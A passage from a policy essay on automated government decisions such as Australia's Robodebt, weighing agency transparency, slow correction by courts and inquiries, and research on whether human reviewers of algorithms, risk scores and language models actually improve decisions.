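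A log of a program's calculations shows only what the software did. The crucial evidence about Robodebt was a piece of legal advice and conversations between officials, which no such log would have contained. Uncovering it took an inquiry that could compel witnesses. A log also helps victims only after someone has established that the method is wrong, which the government resisted for more than four years.

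Automation also let a mistake reach more people before anyone corrected it. Australian newspapers reported at the time that the welfare agency had gone from about 20,000 such debt checks a year to about 20,000 a week. Whiteford notes that the scheme reduced human investigation of mismatched records. An official who looked into Amato's file would have seen that she had stopped work before she claimed, and would probably have closed it. Removing that step allowed the agency to use a bad method on a mass scale and left people to disprove debts themselves, which could mean finding payslips from years before.

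The three cases support both sides, on different points. The dishonesty, the harsh laws and the pressure to save money did not come from computers, and a government with those faults would also treat people badly using paper records. But automation removed officials who might have noticed individual injustices, and it multiplied the number of victims while the people in charge delayed. It later made some of the damage easier to repair, which supports the technocratic case, but only after people had been harmed.

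A list of famous scandals also cannot show how bad manual systems are. People know about Robodebt because one formula affected hundreds of thousands of households in the same way, so victims could see that their letters were alike and sue together. If 500 caseworkers each misread a different rule, their victims might never learn that they had anything in common. Manual systems could therefore be worse than their reputation.

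### Four agencies out of 23

A record is of little use to people who don't know that a computer decided their case. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law authorises to use automated decision-making. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* gives the results:

| What the agency's website disclosed | Agencies |
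| --- | --- |
| It uses automated decision-making | 4 |
| It mentions the subject without confirming any use | 9 |
| Nothing | 10 |

The four were the tax office, the veterans' department, the health department and Services Australia, which runs welfare payments. None of the 23 had published a policy on when and how it automates decisions. One regulator said it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may have been true, because a fee calculator is not AI, but it would have misled readers. The Commissioner, Elizabeth Tydd, recommended that agencies list the decisions they automate and describe every type of system, from simple calculators to machine learning.

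The review counted agencies with permission to automate, so some of the agencies that disclosed nothing may have had nothing to disclose. Kate Chaney therefore overstated the finding when she cited it as showing that at least 23 agencies were using such systems. But citizens still can't tell whether an agency that discloses nothing is using automation, so the first of Bovens's requirements isn't met. This kind of disclosure is also not enough. The health department was one of the four, yet the Ombudsman found that the public could not work out how its aged-care tool reached a result.

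The Royal Commission had asked for more in 2023: websites that explain in plain language how automated decisions work, access for independent experts to the underlying rules, and a public body to audit the systems. When the anti-corruption commission (NACC) reported in 2026, it said the government had since implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations for improving the relevant processes. That may be true of the rules on legal advice and honesty, but the general law on automation was still under consultation that September.

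### Who brought correction, and how long it took

Courts ended Robodebt and have come closest to ending the South African checks, but the Dutch courts prolonged the injustice. The delays were long in every country:

| Case | Practice began | Decisive step | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Government drops averaging during a test case, November 2019 | 4 years and 4 months |
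| Eindhoven families | 2014 | Council of State abandons the strict reading, October 2019 | About 5 years |
| South African grant | April 2022 | High Court ruling, January 2025 | 2 years and 9 months, with the appeal undecided |

A court can rule only on the cases that people bring, and people who live on benefits seldom have a lawyer. Legal aid lawyers and campaigners brought the cases that mattered in Australia and South Africa. A government can also avoid a ruling by conceding an individual case. Before Amato, Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court, and the government reduced her debt to zero before the judges could decide whether the method was lawful. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the tribunals. Their first-level decisions were not published, so someone with an identical debt could not find out that others had won.

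Ombudsmen acted sooner than the courts but had less power. The Dutch ombudsman identified the injustice in Eindhoven in 2017, more than two years before the Council of State changed its position, but could not make the tax administration pay compensation. The Australian ombudsman, who also investigated in 2017, depended on documents from the department under investigation.

Journalists could not order anything either, but they kept the Dutch affair in the news until politicians had to respond. Publicity alone was not enough in Australia. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years, according to the report summary on the Analysis & Policy Observatory website.

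Inquiries uncovered more than any other process, but they came last. The Dutch parliamentary committee reported about six years after the benefits stopped in Eindhoven, and the Australian Royal Commission eight years after Robodebt began. By then both governments had abandoned the practices. The inquiries changed who got the blame and, in Australia, how much the victims received.

Researchers could test whether automation makes these delays longer by collecting errors that agencies eventually admitted in both automated and manual programmes, including small errors that never made the news. For each error, they would record when someone first reported it in writing, when the agency stopped, and how many people it harmed in between. If manual programmes took just as long to stop but harmed far fewer people, the problem would be the speed of the software. An agency could then limit the damage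 by starting every new system on a small number of cases and suspending it once a tribunal had rejected its method several times.

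## Whether human oversight works and what citizens want from it

After Robodebt, it seems natural to demand that a person check a computer's decisions. Humanist declarations and most laws that let governments automate decisions rely on this check. It helps only if the person notices the computer's mistakes and corrects them without making more of her own.

### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of the three approaches protects people reliably.

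A restriction on solely automated decisions encourages agencies to have officials approve an algorithm's results without scrutiny. Many laws also let people request human review afterwards, but that relies on someone the decision has already harmed to ask for it.

Giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London thought matches from a live facial-recognition system were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges tend to trust algorithms too little, detaining defendants whose risk scores favor release. They are also often harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same score.

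The laws that demand "meaningful" oversight expect officials to understand the system and weigh everything relevant. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more, even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to a defendant's risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score.

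Some of this is a matter of arithmetic. An agency usually buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to pick out its bad predictions. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the mistakes but also changes 5% of the correct results will fix 40 decisions and spoil 45. If better software gets only 20 wrong, she will fix 8 and spoil 49. Review reduces the number of errors only when

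share of mistakes caught × number of mistakes > share of correct results spoiled × number of correct results

The better the software is, the surer a reviewer has to be before she changes anything.

Green also argues that oversight rules make people feel safe about systems that nobody should use. In *State v. Loomis*, a man challenged his sentence because the judge had consulted COMPAS, the commercial risk score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the score's accuracy and about due process, but it allowed courts to use COMPAS as long as judges kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have passed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

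The rules can also shift blame downwards. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent black man, the companies that made the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the chief disciplined two of them. The detectives may well have been careless, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

### What happens when judges and officials see a score

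Many of the studies behind this argument tested ordinary people on simple prediction tasks, often online. Officials know more about their work, and the results for them are more mixed.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants judged teachers with the help of a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority.

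This finding has become known as evidence that officials follow advice when it fits their stereotypes, but the participants in the second experiment were not officials. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, the pattern did not appear. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made civil servants alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also behave differently from other people. In either case, the experiments don't support the claim that a computer's authority overwhelms human judgment.

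The best test with a real judge is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Soon after an arrest, a judge either releases the defendant on a signature or demands cash bail. The score uses age and criminal history to estimate whether the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases.

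Randomisation helps with the selective-labels problem, which arises here because nobody learns how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Suppose a judge sees the score in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and decides another 1,000 without it, releasing 750 people on a signature in each group. Without the score, 120 of those released miss court and 630 appear. With it, 110 miss court and 640 appear. Because the cases were assigned at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would appear if released. With the score, the judge releases 10 more of these people, and so demands bail unnecessarily from 10 fewer. The judge also releases 10 fewer people who miss court, so the total number of mistakes falls by 20, even though nobody knows the total.

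In the actual trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it, but the overall rate of mistakes did not change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, for missed court dates and violent crime, following the recommendation automatically would have led to significantly more mistakes than the judge made, mainly by imposing bail on people who didn't need it. A language model used in place of the judge also did worse.

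This seems to conflict with the New York study, in which software ranked defendants by risk better than judges did. But the New York simulation could hold the number of people in jail constant, whereas the Dane County formula was harsher than the judge, recommending bail in about 36% of cases while the judge demanded it in about 25%. The threshold for recommending bail is a policy choice, so a badly chosen one is weak evidence of how well the score ranks people. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used interim data and offer the results as an illustration of their method. The trial shows that a judge can take a score into account without deciding any better, and that removing the judge can make decisions worse.

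Felony sentencing in Virginia also raises doubt about what counts as a bad override. The state gave judges a risk score to help them keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but found no clear benefit to public safety. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as risky because young people reoffend more often.

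These overrides were mistakes as predictions, but the score measures only risk, and many judges think a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old who did the same thing. Green cites this research among his evidence that judges override algorithms in detrimental ways, yet leniency to the young is the kind of judgment that humanists want judges to make. Whether Virginia's judges failed as overseers depends on whether a sentence should reflect blame as well as risk, which no experiment can determine.

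### When reviewers catch mistakes

The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault caused staff to see some scores that had been calculated wrongly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

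They didn't catch every mistake, and the evidence comes from a software fault rather than a randomised trial. Still, Green himself mentions this result as an exception, and the Colorado trial of a child-protection score, which appeared after his article, supports the same conclusion. A blanket claim that people can't work well with algorithms is therefore too strong.

The hotline workers had heard the caller and could look up a family's history themselves. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has little basis for disagreeing with the score. Judges often have other information too. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Utah, takes account of police affidavits giving the grounds for an arrest, because judges may respond to details that the score leaves out.

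Reviewers also need time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely on software too much. An official with two minutes for each file can't check the software's reasoning and will probably approve whatever it recommends.

From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change the category, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. According to accounts by the Panoptykon Foundation and AlgorithmWatch, they lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed that the computer was objective. Australia's aged-care assessors have no power to override most funding decisions.

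Accountability can make officials either less or more likely to defer to an algorithm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that people show less automation bias when they expect to answer for their decisions. But if a clerk has to write a justification only when she disagrees with the software, agreeing is safer for her. An agency that wants independent judgment should ask for reasons in both cases, or at least check a random sample of the cases where officials agreed with the software. It can also have officials record a provisional decision before they see the software's answer, which Green considers one of the more promising ideas. This takes longer, though, and reduces the savings that led the agency to buy the software.

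### Reviewing a language model

The clearest experiments on people who work with language models come from medicine. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. The half who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 along with their usual reference works scored 76%, and the others scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

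Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite failure in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice available from a language model. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the group whose advice had no deliberate errors.

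Both trials are small, and a diagnosis usually has a right answer, which many welfare decisions lack. The models have also improved a great deal since the trials, which makes the first problem worse because ignoring a better model leads to more avoidable errors. It may also make the second worse, since a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct answers is likely to read the next one less carefully. An agency can't rely on a general instruction to "check the output" to deal with either problem.

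### Would people accept worse decisions from a human?

Citizens may want a human reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't improve accuracy. Boehmer (2024) says in *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance* that people generally see decisions by algorithms as less legitimate than decisions by humans, and that adding a human may make a system seem more legitimate even if its decisions get worse.

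He cites an experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, which supports only part of this. Starke and Lünich asked 572 people to assess EU decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants tended to see decisions by the AI system alone as illegitimate. They thought decisions by politicians alone gave citizens the most say, but they rated joint decisions as highly as politicians' decisions for process and results. The experiment did not vary how good the decisions were, so it can't show that people would accept worse ones.

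Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) came closer to testing that in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*. They gave people short descriptions of public decisions and varied the data, the safeguards, the errors and the importance of the decision. A human in the loop made an algorithm seem more legitimate even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. The effect was largest for important decisions, such as those about parole, policing and health care. Participants also penalised human decision-makers more than algorithms for the same errors, which conflicts with Sunstein's view that people forgive algorithms less readily.

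*Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* (Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson, 2024) helps to explain why people want a human. About 9,000 Americans chose between pairs of decision-makers for pretrial release or bank loans. The descriptions showed whether each decision-maker was a person or an algorithm, how many of those it approved went on to offend or default, and how often it wrongly refused white and minority applicants. Respondents wanted much the same results from humans and algorithms, but leaned towards the human when performance was equal. This preference came from a group who expected humans to do better in real life, while another group preferred algorithms because they expected algorithms to do better.

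So some people want a human involved because they believe a human will make good decisions. They might change their minds if they saw evidence that the reviewer made decisions worse. Others may want a person to decide for the reasons Tasioulas and Susienka give, whatever the error rate. None of these experiments separates the two groups cleanly.

Polls are less informative because they rarely mention a drawback. In a British survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2023, 59% said they would be more comfortable with AI if there were clear procedures for appealing to a human. In the 2025 edition, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable, up from 62%. People who want to be able to appeal to a human may not want a human to decide every case.

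A better survey would ask respondents to choose between a benefits system that wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 valid claims, with a person available on appeal, and one that wrongly refuses 60, with an official who decides each case. Researchers would then vary the second number to find out how many extra mistakes people would accept, and ask the same question about parking fines and prison sentences. They should include many people who live on benefits, since most respondents to a general survey will never be affected by those 20 extra refusals.

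### Why approval doesn't settle legitimacy

Such a survey would measure whether people accept a system, not whether its power over them is justified. Waldman and Martin's result shows how much the two can differ. If a human in the loop wins approval even when serious errors are likely, an agency could raise approval by hiring people to confirm decisions without reviewing them. That would do nothing for people who were wrongly refused, and it would give the public the false sense of security that worries Green.

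People can also distrust a procedure that treats them more fairly. Boehmer gives the example of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. The usual method funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. If 60 of 100 voters want projects in the north of the city and 40 want projects in the south, the north may get everything. A newer method, called equal shares, in effect gives every voter the same amount of virtual money to spend on projects she supports, so the southern voters can fund something too. But it is hard to carry out by hand and can produce strange results, such as a project losing when it would have won if one of its supporters had stayed at home. Voters who can't follow the calculation may trust the result less.

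Adding an official would not help these voters. Boehmer proposes giving them an explanation that lets them check the result without following the calculation, such as a list that shows whose virtual money paid for each project. A welfare agency could do something similar when its rules are precise, by showing a claimant the income and the limit it used. This is much harder when the decision depends on how badly an illness affects someone's life.

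Public approval still matters because people who think a system is unfair may stop claiming what they are entitled to or stop cooperating with the agency. Their reasons may also point to a real fault, such as a form that has no room for their situation. In Estlund's theory, power has to be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, so a reasonable objection could count against a system even if only 5% of people raised it. A poll can help uncover such an objection, but the number of people who raise it doesn't show whether it is reasonable.

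### What would justify a human, or justify dropping one

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before it uses an algorithm for a serious decision, it would have to justify this in writing and show that its officials can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has to approve surveillance technology. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, he would ban outright. Elsewhere, the human's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted:

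| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Software decides most or all cases | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |

A technocrat will point out that the burden of proof falls only on the algorithm. When evidence is missing, officials keep deciding as before, and nobody has to show that they decide well. If they wrongly refuse 60 of every 1,000 valid claims, people are also harmed during each year the agency spends proving the case for an algorithm. It would be fairer to hold officials and algorithms to the same test, while still starting any new system on a small scale.

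A trial that randomly assigned cases to software with or without a human reviewer would test whether requiring one is justified. Agencies can also test reviewers during ordinary work by mixing in planted files whose correct outcomes are known. Suppose an agency plants 50 wrong refusals and 50 correct ones. If reviewers overturn 40 of the wrong refusals and 2 of the correct ones, the review is clearly worth having. If they overturn 5 of each, they are choosing more or less at random. Agencies can't tell good reviewers from bad ones by the number of overrides alone, though a rate as low as Poland's suggests that hardly anyone is reviewing.

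Some mistakes are worse than others, so reviewers might be worth keeping even if they spoil more decisions than they fix. If reviewers can only turn refusals into approvals, their mistakes cost the agency money, while the mistakes they correct would have left someone without care. A legislature could decide how much money that protection is worth.

The evidence would favour dropping routine human review where the law leaves little room for judgment, tests show that the software applies it correctly, and reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. Dutch child benefit probably meets the first condition. Claimants would still need a person to appeal to, because tests won't find every error in the records.

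Evidence that human reviewers miss the software's errors doesn't automatically justify letting it decide alone. An agency may have told the public that its system was safe because an official checked every result. If a trial then shows that the officials catch almost no errors, the agency can no longer defend the system on those grounds, and has to improve the software or stop using it.

People who want a human decision out of respect for the person it affects need evidence that the official really decides, more than evidence about error rates. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same realistic practice case and randomly reversing the software's recommendation for some of them. Officials can reasonably let good advice influence them. But if nearly all of them follow whichever recommendation they are shown, claimants are getting a decision made by the software and only signed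 by an official.
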